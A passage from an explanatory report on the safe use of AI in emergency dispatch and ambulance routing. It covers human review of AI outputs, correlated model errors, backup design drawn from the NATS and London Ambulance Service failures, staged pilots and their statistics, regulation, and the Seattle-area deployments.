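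The size of the AI's error does not determine V. If an AI always rated callers' breathing problems one point too high, the service could subtract a point, and V would be close to zero. V would be large if the AI gave nearly every caller the same score while nurses' judgements varied widely. Asking a nurse would then be worthwhile if breathing mattered to the decision.

The researchers tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, trying to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper. Predictions from GPT-5-mini's assessments alone were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Human judgements on all ten aspects of a paper reduced the error to 0.481, and the AI's assessments plus human judgements on the three best aspects reduced it to 0.475. Sending people the aspects where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree worked less well.

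The best three criteria for every paper were the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance, so a fixed checklist would have done just as well. That is encouraging for emergency services because staff can learn a checklist. But a language model had extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and Tan and colleagues say the results are probably optimistic and that nobody has tested the method in higher-stakes fields such as medicine.

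Selective review has a serious weakness when the tool estimates its own chance of error. If the tool is wrong but confident, that estimate is low and the case never reaches a person. Suppose a tool makes 200 errors in 10,000 calls and sends the 1,000 calls it is least sure about to a nurse. Those calls contain 120 of the errors, and she catches 90% of them. She misses 12, and she can't catch the other 80 because she never sees those calls, so 92 errors remain.

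Tan and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their method. Only the AI assesses the factors that people don't review, and an AI tends to repeat its mistakes from case to case. Their rule never chose ethics for human review because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, and a rare but grave problem can go unreviewed for the same reason. They recommend that a person always assess such factors and that a random sample of cases get a full review. In a dispatch centre, the factors that a person always assesses would include consciousness and breathing.

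A random sample helps the service estimate how many confident errors there are, but it protects few patients. If the centre in the example reviewed 300 of the 9,000 confident calls, it would expect to find fewer than three of the 80 errors, and about one such sample in 15 would contain none. EDPS adds that reviewers of these samples usually see a decision only after it has taken effect, and suggests sampling high-risk cases more heavily.

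People may also treat the fact that a tool has handed over a case as information about that case. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with a second group of clinicians. Where a prediction was likely to be wrong, this group instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for those who saw the predictions and 62% without AI. But they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the message implied nothing about the diagnosis.

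This was a best case for selective review, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A real tool would also have shown some high-confidence errors. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before undertreated patients only slightly more often than without AI, which may mean training helps. But they also differed from the others in age and profession, so their experience may not be the reason.

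### The US test of independent review

US medical-device law gives developers a reason to make checking possible. Since 2016, it has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. One condition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, is that a healthcare professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on that recommendation when treating a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that doesn't meet this condition as a device.

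The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier. CITI Program, a training provider, reports that the FDA wants the software or its labelling to describe in plain language what data the software needs, how the developer tested it and what its known limits are. The output should also flag missing or unusual patient data.

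Emergency tools will rarely qualify for the exemption. The FDA's 2022 guidance ruled out software for time-critical decisions under a separate condition, about the kind of recommendation it gives. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the new guidance takes the same overall approach but covers time-critical decisions under the condition on independent review, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to National Law Review.

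Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", but one example in the guidance suggests a broad reading. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the guidance as saying that software predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. If a day can be too short, a cardiac arrest alert that gives no reasons and calls for a decision within seconds would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption. Software that picks a hospital for a suspected stroke probably wouldn't either. The exemption also covers only software for healthcare professionals, so a tool for call-takers without clinical training may not qualify however much time they have.

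The EU ignores human involvement when it decides whether a dispatch tool is high-risk, whereas the US counts a real opportunity for review in the developer's favour. For emergency care, the results are similar, because the FDA doubts that the opportunity is real when time is short. The FDA still tests whether professionals could review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they do.

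## Redundancy and fallback when the tool or the check fails

A person who checks a tool's output will miss some of its errors and has nothing to check if the tool stops working. A service therefore also needs redundancy, a second way to reach a safe result when the first fails. The most familiar form is a second copy of the same system. This helps if a server or power supply fails, but identical copies of a model could all fail in the same way, as *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) points out.

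### Four kinds of backup

Suppose a routing tool recommends a heart centre for a man with chest pain. Its data feed lists the centre as open, but the catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, closed an hour ago. A second data source, such as a nurse who answers the phone there, would reveal the closure, but a better model reading the same feed would not. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that vote on a decision. They can fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence, however varied the models are.

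Running a second model of a different type, such as a decision tree alongside a neural network, can catch mistakes that only one of them makes. If the neural network puts too much weight on an odd phrase in the paramedic's notes, the decision tree may give a different answer, and the software can alert a person to the conflict. Neither model can account for a symptom that nobody recorded.

A simple rule or monitor blocks any output that breaks a written limit, such as "no suspected heart attack goes to a hospital without a catheter laboratory". Engineers can test such a rule much more fully than a learned model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for autonomous machines, with a simple, verified safety layer beside the machine-learning one. Its safety guarantee assumes that the simple layer never fails in the conditions for which engineers verified it, and covers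 only the subsystems that the layer monitors. Similarly, a rule about catheter laboratories doesn't prevent the tool from sending a patient to a hospital that has one but no free bed.

The last kind is a manual procedure, in which staff work with phones, radio and paper. It covers almost any fault that somebody notices, including the loss of every computer, but not a wrong answer that looks right. Under the EU rules, having a manual procedure does not take a dispatch tool out of the high-risk class.

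| Backup | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second data source | Wrong or out-of-date input | Errors in the model; errors that reach both sources |
| Differently built model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Gaps and errors in the data both models use |
| Simple rule or monitor | Outputs that break a written limit | Wrong outputs within the limit |
| Manual procedure | Crashes, and any other fault staff have noticed | Unnoticed errors; more work than staff can handle |

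### How much a shared fault costs

A backup gives less protection than it seems to if one fault can disable both it and the main system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. If solids plug a pipe that feeds two pressure sensors, the plug is the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. Other typical coupling factors are shared software, staff, procedures or location.

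Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with automatic protection systems, usually handles this with the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that a channel fails, and b the share of its failures that come from a common cause. Each channel fails independently with probability (1 − b)p, and a common cause disables both with probability bp. The probability that both fail is therefore about

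((1 − b)p)² + bp

With p at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Probability that both fail | Double failures per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 0.01% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 20 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 108 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 503 |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 |

Even a b of 10% makes double failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the channels failed independently. Common causes account for 100 of the 108 double failures, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 100. Keeping two channels and reducing b to 1% would reduce it to 20.

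Engineers can estimate b from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. Rausand reports that the checklist gives a b of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals. These ranges are for safety equipment and may not hold for two machine-learning models.

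The model also assumes that a common cause disables every channel at once. But in Rausand's example, gas detectors in a humid room may fail a long time apart, so regular tests could find the first broken detector before the others fail.

### Why two models often make the same mistake

Two models trained on the same records tend to have a large b because they learn from the same gaps and errors. If a service's records describe many heart attacks in women as anxiety, a neural network and a decision tree will probably both underrate those cases.

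Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on one table of Californian house prices and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlation was strong among three quite different methods, including gradient boosting, which the MADLAD tool also uses. A different design helped more with photographs, where networks designed for images made errors that were only weakly correlated with those of other models. The researchers did not try to maximise their models' accuracy, so the figures may differ for a finished product.

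Language models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. This matters for a backup because software can flag two different answers for a person to settle, but two identical wrong answers look like confirmation. When both were wrong, pairs of more accurate models gave the same answer more often, even if they came from different companies, so a service that buys the two best models may get less independence than it expects.

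Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

The correlation between models' errors varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, including the now dated GPT-4o. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because nobody could have foreseen certain events. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, and those of repeated answers from one model at 0.73 to 0.91. Switching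 to another model therefore helps, but its errors are still far from independent of the first model's.

Conventional programs can also fail together. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Over a million test inputs, they counted 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected from independent programs.

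*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a difference in provider or architecture is weak evidence that two models fail independently, and recommends measuring how they behave. An ambulance service could run both models on 10,000 past cases with known outcomes. If each is wrong in 100 cases, independent models would both be wrong in about one. If both are wrong in 40, then b, the share of the first model's errors that the second also makes, is about 40%, and the second model can catch at most 60 of the first one's 100 errors.

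### The flight plan that stopped both systems

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped working. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

The trigger was a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to find the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to the plan, and the software correctly rejected two of them because they were not in the airline's original. It then accepted DVL, the code for Deauville in France, because DVL also appeared in the original, where it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK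 airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false information from reaching controllers.

The backup took over immediately, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both systems stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. In the formula, b was low for a power cut and 100% for this fault. NATS, the company that runs the service, and the software's manufacturer told the review panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware and connection failures.

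NATS staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. They concentrated on aircraft already in the air, because the stored data became less accurate as those aircraft changed speed, height or route. NATS restricted departures to match, and by 1 p.m. it was allowing only 30 flights an hour. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. An ambulance service can't postpone emergencies, so its manual procedure has to handle the full volume of calls.

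Recovery was slow because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, which sent it again whenever engineers reconnected the system. The engineers did not seek the manufacturer's help for more than four hours. The manufacturer then found the solution within about 30 minutes.

NATS estimated that raising manual capacity to 80% of the automatic system's would require about 200 more staff, cost £10.75 million a year and introduce more errors. The panel agreed that this was not justified, but thought the system should have been able to set aside data that would stop it. NATS objected that the software could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, so stopping was the safest response. But nothing required the main system to stop the backup too, and the manufacturer accepted in hindsight that the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup.

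### The day London's ambulance service gave up paper

The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the opposite problem arose in October 1992, when the service's computer kept running but staff could no longer correct it.

For months, staff had used new dispatch software that printed each call on paper and let them correct an ambulance's status or override the software's choice. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, the service switched to the full system. Managers removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room and required staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. They also told staff to keep radio conversations to a minimum.

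The software needed almost perfect information on where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It didn't get this, partly because there were radio black spots and crews did not always press the right status buttons. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent one that was not the closest. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and the average wait for an answer peaked at about ten minutes. Error messages piled up and slowed the software further. At one point staff cleared the message queue to speed up the software, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

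The service had used radio conversations as a second source of data and paper as part of a manual procedure. It gave up much of both on the day it began to rely fully on software that the inquiry found was incomplete and not fully tested.

By the afternoon of 27 October, the service had gone back to its earlier method. Call-takers entered calls on the computer and printed them, staff contacted the station nearest to the incident to choose an ambulance, and the computer sent the order. The service also put more call-takers on each shift. This worked reasonably well, and staff were comfortable with a method they already knew.

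Just after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer itself failed. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out an ambulance, and after three weeks none was left. The standby server did not take over as it should have, and nobody had tested whether it would while the system was using printers. Staff checked the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then used paper, telephone and radio for everything. Disruption was small because few calls came in at that hour, so it is unclear whether staff could have managed this way at noon.

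### A backup design for hospital routing

The design below draws on the four kinds of backup and the lessons of the two failures. It is an untested proposal, and its figures are invented. It leaves out a second model, which would probably share too many errors with the first to be worth adding. Hospital routing needs strong backups because a patient sent to the wrong hospital loses time before anyone notices. It also can't stop, as the flight-planning software did, because a patient in an ambulance still needs a destination.

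When the tool recommends a specialist unit, a dispatcher needs to confirm the unit's capacity by phone, on a network that does not also carry the data feed. Suppose the feed and the phone answer are each wrong in 1% of cases, and b is the share of those errors that have a common cause. If the person who answers reads from the screen that supplies the feed, b might be 50%, and both would be wrong for about 50 patients in 10,000. If she asks the doctor on duty, b might be 5%, and both would be wrong for about six.

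The ambulance can set off for the specialist centre before the call confirms that the unit is open. Suppose the call takes two minutes and the two hospitals lie in opposite directions. If the crew waits, every patient loses two minutes. If it sets off at once, only patients who find the unit closed lose time, about four minutes for the drive out and back. Setting off at once therefore loses less time on average, as long as the unit is more likely to be open than closed.

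A simple rule then removes every hospital that lacks the service the patient needs. The rule should use a list of services that the hospitals check each month and the condition that the paramedic enters herself. If it took the condition from the tool's diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis would make the rule unreliable too. The list may also be wrong, so the screen should show the hospitals the rule removed, and the paramedic should be able to restore one if its staff confirm they can treat the patient.

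When the data are stale and nobody answers the phone, the crew goes to a default destination. Suppose an open unit stays open for ten hours on average, with a constant chance of closing. The chance that it has closed since the last update is less than 1% after five minutes, about 10% after an hour and 26% after three hours. A service might therefore treat data more than five minutes old as unknown.

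Local doctors would choose the defaults in advance for each area and condition, and crews would carry them on a printed card. The best default is sometimes a more distant hospital. In the earlier example of a hospital 12 minutes away and a specialist centre 35 minutes away, a 26% chance that the unit is closed raises the break-even probability only from 26% to about 35%, so a patient with a 40% chance of needing the specialist should still go to the centre. In a long outage, a dispatcher would have to keep a tally of patients and switch crews to a second choice before the default hospital filled up.

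Staff need to practise working without the tool. A crew that has followed a ranked list for two years may have forgotten which hospital offers what. Crews and dispatchers can start with replayed cases and then work without the list for a quiet hour, with a supervisor ready to restore it. Some exercises should use a feed that has frozen on "open", as it might in a cyberattack. Hospitals should take part, as the Civil Aviation Authority's panel wanted airlines and airports to rehearse major failures together.

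For a service with 1,000 severe patients a year, ten hospitals and 220 crew members and dispatchers, the costs might look like this:

| Part of the design | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone confirmation | Two minutes per patient for one person at each end | 67 |
| List of services | One hour a month per hospital | 120 |
| Default destinations | Five doctors meet for four hours, twice a year | 40 |
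| Practice without the tool | Four hours a year per person | 880 |

The total is about 1,100 hours, or two-thirds of a full-time post at 1,700 hours a year. Practice takes up most of that time and is an obvious target for cuts, but the other parts depend on staff knowing what to do. The hours rise sharply if dispatchers are too busy to make the calls, because staffing one extra desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time posts.

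Small services could share that desk with their neighbours. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) offers some precedent, describing several layers of contingency plans, often with support from other ambulance services. But if the neighbour uses the same routing software and capacity feed, one fault could leave both services working from paper and relying on the same desk at the same time.

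## How to stage a pilot before wider use

A service that has chosen a tool, trained people to check it and written a fallback plan still doesn't know whether these will work with its own callers and staff. It can find out in five stages: replay of past cases, simulation under stress, shadow operation, advice to a few trained operators on lower-risk cases, and then wider use. Only the last two affect patients or drivers, so the service should find as many faults as it can in the first three. Ramos also wants police dispatch to adopt AI in phases, and warns that a rushed start could lead to delayed responses and lawsuits.

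Few developers of the newest tools have tried them in live use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, sorted 127 reports on language models in road and transit operations by how thoroughly developers had tested the models. Three reports contained only a design, 26 a working demonstration, and 97 a measured test on past data or in simulation. One described a limited live pilot, and none described sustained routine use.

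### Replay and simulation

In a replay, the service runs the tool on past cases with known outcomes. With little effort, the service can then measure how many emergencies the tool misses, whether its probabilities are accurate and which groups of patients it serves badly. The records must be newer than those the developer used for training, and the tool must be given only the information staff had at the time. For example, if the record of a fainting call includes a note that the crew added on arrival, the tool will appear more accurate than it is.

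A replay can't show what would have happened if someone had acted on the output. On a recording, the caller answers only the questions the call-taker asked. If an alert would have prompted the call-taker to ask about breathing, the recording doesn't contain the answer.

Good averages can also hide poor results in the cases that matter most. Li and colleagues describe a comparison in which signal-control programs generated by a language model reduced average delay but responded less well to an emergency than hand-written rules. In a simulation of Songdo, South Korea, another system cut emergency vehicles' waiting time to 7.5 seconds, from 22.0 under a rival controller, but slowed ordinary traffic. A service should therefore set separate pass marks for severe cases and for everything else before it sees the results.

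A simulation can test conditions that the records may lack, such as three times the usual number of calls, a frozen data feed or a closed bridge. Staff work through the cases on a training system while the service measures how quickly they notice a fault and whether the fallback can handle the load. Such an exercise might have shown the London Ambulance Service in 1992 that its standby server would not take over. But a simulation includes only the dangers its designers thought of, and staff in an exercise expect trouble, so they may notice faults sooner than they would in normal work.

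### Shadow operation

The tool now runs on live data, but nobody sees its output. This reveals technical faults that don't appear in a replay, such as late data or the undersized servers that disrupted the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial.

The length of this stage should depend on how many real emergencies it includes. In Copenhagen, about one call in 152 was a cardiac arrest. If a tool finds about 85% of arrests, a service needs about 300 arrests to estimate that figure to within four percentage points, which means about 46,000 calls. A centre that takes 100 medical calls a day would need 15 months. It could finish sooner by pooling results with neighbouring centres that use the same version of the tool. Someone also has to match each call to what the crew or hospital found, because otherwise the service learns only how often the tool agreed with the call-taker.

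Shadow operation can't show whether the tool's output will change what staff do. The Copenhagen alerts largely failed to change it. Shadow operation also can't show whether a patient would have done better at the hospital the tool recommended when the crew took her to a different one.

### Advice to a few trained operators

At the fourth stage, the output starts to influence decisions about real people. The service can limit harm by starting with less urgent cases, as the Swedish trial of ambulance ranking did, and with staff who have practised rejecting bad suggestions.

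DECIDE-AI, published by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues in 2022, is a guideline for reporting small live studies of clinical AI that come after laboratory tests and before large trials. It has 17 items specific to AI. Researchers should report who used the tool and how they were trained, when and why users departed from its recommendations, and how their use changed with practice. They should also report any changes to the tool during the study, and any errors or harm. Following the guideline doesn't make a pilot safe, but a service that plans to report these things has to record them from the first day, because many of them, such as the reason for an override, are impossible to reconstruct later.

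The service also needs to handle similar cases without the tool during the same period, for comparison. It can randomise each case or alternate weeks with and without the tool. The one live pilot in the review by Li and colleagues alternated weeks. In that pilot, a language model called Traffic-R1 proposed signal timings for ten junctions in the weekday evening peak, and experts had to approve the routine plans. Over six weeks, the average queue was about 9% shorter with the model (31.3) than under manual control (34.5). The developers did not state the unit, match the weeks for traffic demand or estimate the uncertainty. Each method was used for about three weeks, so one wet week could account for much of the difference.

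A small pilot provides little evidence about rare harm, staff who did not want the tool, or patients sicker than those it included. A service should widen use one step at a time, first to more staff, then to more hours and finally to more urgent cases, so that it can tell which change caused a problem.

For a hospital-routing tool, the conditions for leaving each stage might look like this. The thresholds are invented, and a service would have to set its own before the pilot starts.

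| Stage | What the service must show before moving on |
|---|---|
| Replay | The tool's first choice could treat the patient in at least 98% of last year's cases, and in nearly as many cases among patients who needed an interpreter |
| Simulation under stress | Crews notice a frozen capacity feed within five minutes and switch to the default destinations |
| Shadow operation | Over 2,000 journeys, a phone call confirms that the first choice is open at least 99% of the time |
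| Advice on lower-risk cases | Patients reach suitable care no later than similar patients without the tool, and crews still make the confirming call |
| Each step of wider use | The same results hold for the new staff, hours or patients |

### What a record without harm can prove

Managers may want to expand a pilot because nobody has come to harm. How much reassurance this gives depends on the number of cases. Suppose that the tool causes serious harm in a fraction p of cases, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a record that clean would occur only 5% of the time:

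(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Cases with no harm | Harm rates this rules out |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 1,245 | Above about 0.24%, or 1 in 415 |
| 10,000 | Above about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333 |
| 300,000 | Above about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The Swedish ranking trial analysed 1,245 situations. Even if the tool had given advice in all of them and nobody had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 415. Reaching 300,000 takes a long time even in a large city. Seattle Fire Department's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026) reports that the department received 197,926 calls of all kinds in 2025. At that rate, it would need about 18 months even if every call counted.

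Often most calls shouldn't count. A tool can miss a cardiac arrest only when there is one, and at Copenhagen's rate, 1,000 calls would include about seven. If the tool found all seven, it could still be missing up to 35% of arrests. (The 3/n rule is too rough for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

Cases in a pilot may not be independent. If a capacity feed works correctly all summer, 5,000 patients may reach the right hospital, but those cases provide much less evidence than 5,000 separate tests of the feed would.

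The rule can also help a service decide how fast to expand. After n clean cases, the record is consistent with up to about three harmful events in the next n cases, or about 30 in the next 10n. A service that reviews its results at least every time its total number of cases doubles keeps this upper limit at about three per step. Starting from 1,245 cases, it would take eight doublings to pass 300,000. This is slow, but a service that expands faster should be able to state how many patients it is prepared to put at risk.

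### Stopping rules and near misses

A rule that stops the pilot only when a patient is harmed would often fail to stop a dangerous tool. If a tool harms one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 500 patients has a 61% chance of seeing no harm. When a serious event does occur, the service should pause and investigate, even if the tool may not have caused it. One harmful event in 1,245 cases, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.24% to 0.38%. The service can restart the count without that event only after it has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the earlier stages.

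Near misses give an earlier warning because they are more common. A near miss is an error that could have hurt someone but didn't, because someone caught it or by luck. Suppose shadow operation found potentially harmful errors in 2% of cases, so the service expects 20 in a pilot of 1,000. It could decide beforehand to pause the pilot at the thirtieth such error. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of an unnecessary pause is about 2%. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the chance of a pause is about 95%.

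Such a rule works only if staff report near misses, so reporting has to take seconds and carry no blame. A low count may mean that the tool is good or that people are too busy to report. The service can find out which by having someone review a random sample of cases and compare the errors found with those staff reported. It should also record whether a check or luck prevented harm. For example, if a crew went to the wrong hospital but the patient turned out to have indigestion, the human check failed and luck prevented the harm.

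The person who decides whether to stop the pilot should not depend on its success, and someone with the power to switch the tool off must be on duty at all hours.

### When the law treats a trial as a pilot

A pilot limits how many people a faulty tool can hurt, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each of them. If the tool misses a cardiac arrest, the patient is in as much danger during a pilot as in wider use. The risk may be higher in a pilot because staff are still learning when to distrust the tool. To make a pilot safer, a service has to choose less urgent cases, add extra checks and make sure it can stop the pilot.

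US federal policy recognises this only in part. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. It presumes that AI performing safety-critical functions in emergency services or traffic control is high-impact. An agency can run a pilot without meeting every minimum practice on these conditions:

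- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it and keeps a central record of it.
- People can choose to take part, after proper notice, where possible.
- The agency still follows the minimum practices where practicable.

"Where possible" matters a great deal for emergency calls, because a caller can rarely stop to consider whether to take part. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover city and county dispatch centres.

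The EU's AI Act is stricter. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a provider that wants to run such a test on an Annex III system before the system meets the high-risk requirements must submit a plan to the national authority, get approval and register the test. In some countries, a test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. The provider must report serious incidents, and must suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output, and a routing decision is hard to reverse once an ambulance has driven to the wrong hospital.

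Article 60 also requires informed consent from the test's subjects, with an exception for law enforcement but none for ambulance services. Patients bear most of the risk but would have no say if a provider argued that only the dispatchers are subjects. It is safer to meet the Act's requirements first and then introduce the finished tool in stages.

The time limit also restricts what a test can prove. A centre that takes 100 medical calls a day would handle 36,500 in 12 months, so even a test that found no harm would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 12,000 calls.

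### Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, started with its non-emergency line, where its dispatch centre introduced Ava, a voice assistant from the Seattle company Aurelian, in late 2024. Callers to that line had sometimes waited 10 to 15 minutes, and the staff who answered it also took 911 calls. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that Ava has since handled more than 220,000 calls. Callers can ask for a person, and Ava transfers them to one if it detects an emergency.

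More than a year later, the centre began piloting a second Aurelian tool, Cora, on 911 calls. Cora records notes and addresses and suggests questions, but it doesn't talk to callers. The centre's director described it as an assistant that confirms dispatchers have collected all the information, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*.

This sequence is sensible because the county gave the software less authority when it extended its use to more dangerous calls. Ava deals with callers by itself, while Cora only helps a dispatcher who is already on the line. But the centre can learn little about Cora from its experience with Ava, because the two do different jobs. Ava also went live on the day of a major storm, so the centre did not have a quiet start.

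The 220,000 calls are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the count doesn't show how often Ava treated an emergency as routine. If 1% of the callers had an emergency (an invented figure), only 2,200 calls tested whether Ava could recognise one. KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) describes a demonstration for neighbouring Kitsap County in which Ava transferred a caller who said he thought he was following a drunk driver. A caller who mentions a headache and starts to slur his words would be a harder test.

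### Seattle

Seattle's fire department also began with a less risky use. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen tool, signed a data-sharing agreement with the department in 2019. The department first used the AI to check completed calls for missing questions, then turned on live prompts in December 2023. The AI now listens to every 911 medical call and, when it classifies a patient's problem as minor, suggests that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas.

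Earlier success at detecting cardiac arrests or checking completed calls doesn't show that the live nurse-line prompts are safe. A false cardiac arrest alert may send an unnecessary ambulance, but the nurse-line prompts are meant to identify patients who can wait, so a wrong prompt can delay an ambulance that a patient needs.

The department told Beekman in May 2026 that it had not informed callers or held a public review. It had also not assessed the AI under the city's surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of certain technologies that observe or analyse people. Corti had publicly advertised its work in Seattle, and The Urbanist lists a test of Corti among the city's AI pilots. But the listing describes the test as analysis of "non-emergency calls", so it would not have told 911 callers that AI was analysing their calls.

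The department has been more open about other technology. The city auditor published Garcia and Jones's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2022) of the department's older dispatch software, which recommends what kind of unit to send. In 2026, the department held four public meetings on a proposal for up to three drones. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot of another Corti product, an app that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. It explains that crews will tell patients about the app and turn it off if they object. Paramedics also check the transcript and summary before copying anything into the medical record. Even this pilot has weaknesses. It has a minimum length of six months but no maximum, and in the form's section on metrics, the department wrote only that it would analyse the data with Corti.

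According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned the city that the AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, but the department began using it on live calls without addressing that risk. Experts now want the city to suspend the prompts until it has completed a public evaluation.

City officials reply that a trained dispatcher makes every decision and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti is not allowed to use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire chief told the city council in September that the department has a limited number of units and needs the nurse line to relieve them. The department has also promised to be open about its future use of AI. These points are reasonable and the prompts may well help,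 but dispatchers' freedom to ignore prompts doesn't show how often they catch wrong ones.

Corti's 2024 press release credited its AI with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. The increase shows that dispatchers responded to the prompts, but not whether the right patients went to the nurse. The department's medical director had hoped that dispatchers would use the line more consistently, but said in 2025 that this had not happened. He still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. The department had no figures to share on whether callers were better off, so the public evidence did not justify extending it.

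The lack of outcome data is the most serious problem. In 2022, the department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its time standards and stopped tracking patients' waits for them. That year, before the live prompts began, a 71-year-old woman waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line. She died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit, which the ambulance contractor settled in 2026. The AI had no part in her case, but the city could not easily detect a similar delay today. The chief acknowledged the gap in tracking, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

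The University of Washington is evaluating the prompts. City officials gave no details of the study in September. NewsBreak's *AI now used on all Seattle 911 medical calls, experts urge review*, an AI-generated news summary, says that no results or timeline are available and that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on all the city's AI uses. To find harmful errors, the researchers would need the contractor's records of waiting times and hospital records for the patients whom dispatchers transferred.

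The city could help the evaluation by returning the prompts to shadow operation. Dispatchers would stop seeing them, as the experts want, but the software would still record which callers it would have sent to the nurse. Researchers could then compare the tool's recommendations with those callers' needs without exposing anyone to a wrong prompt.

### Monitoring after expansion

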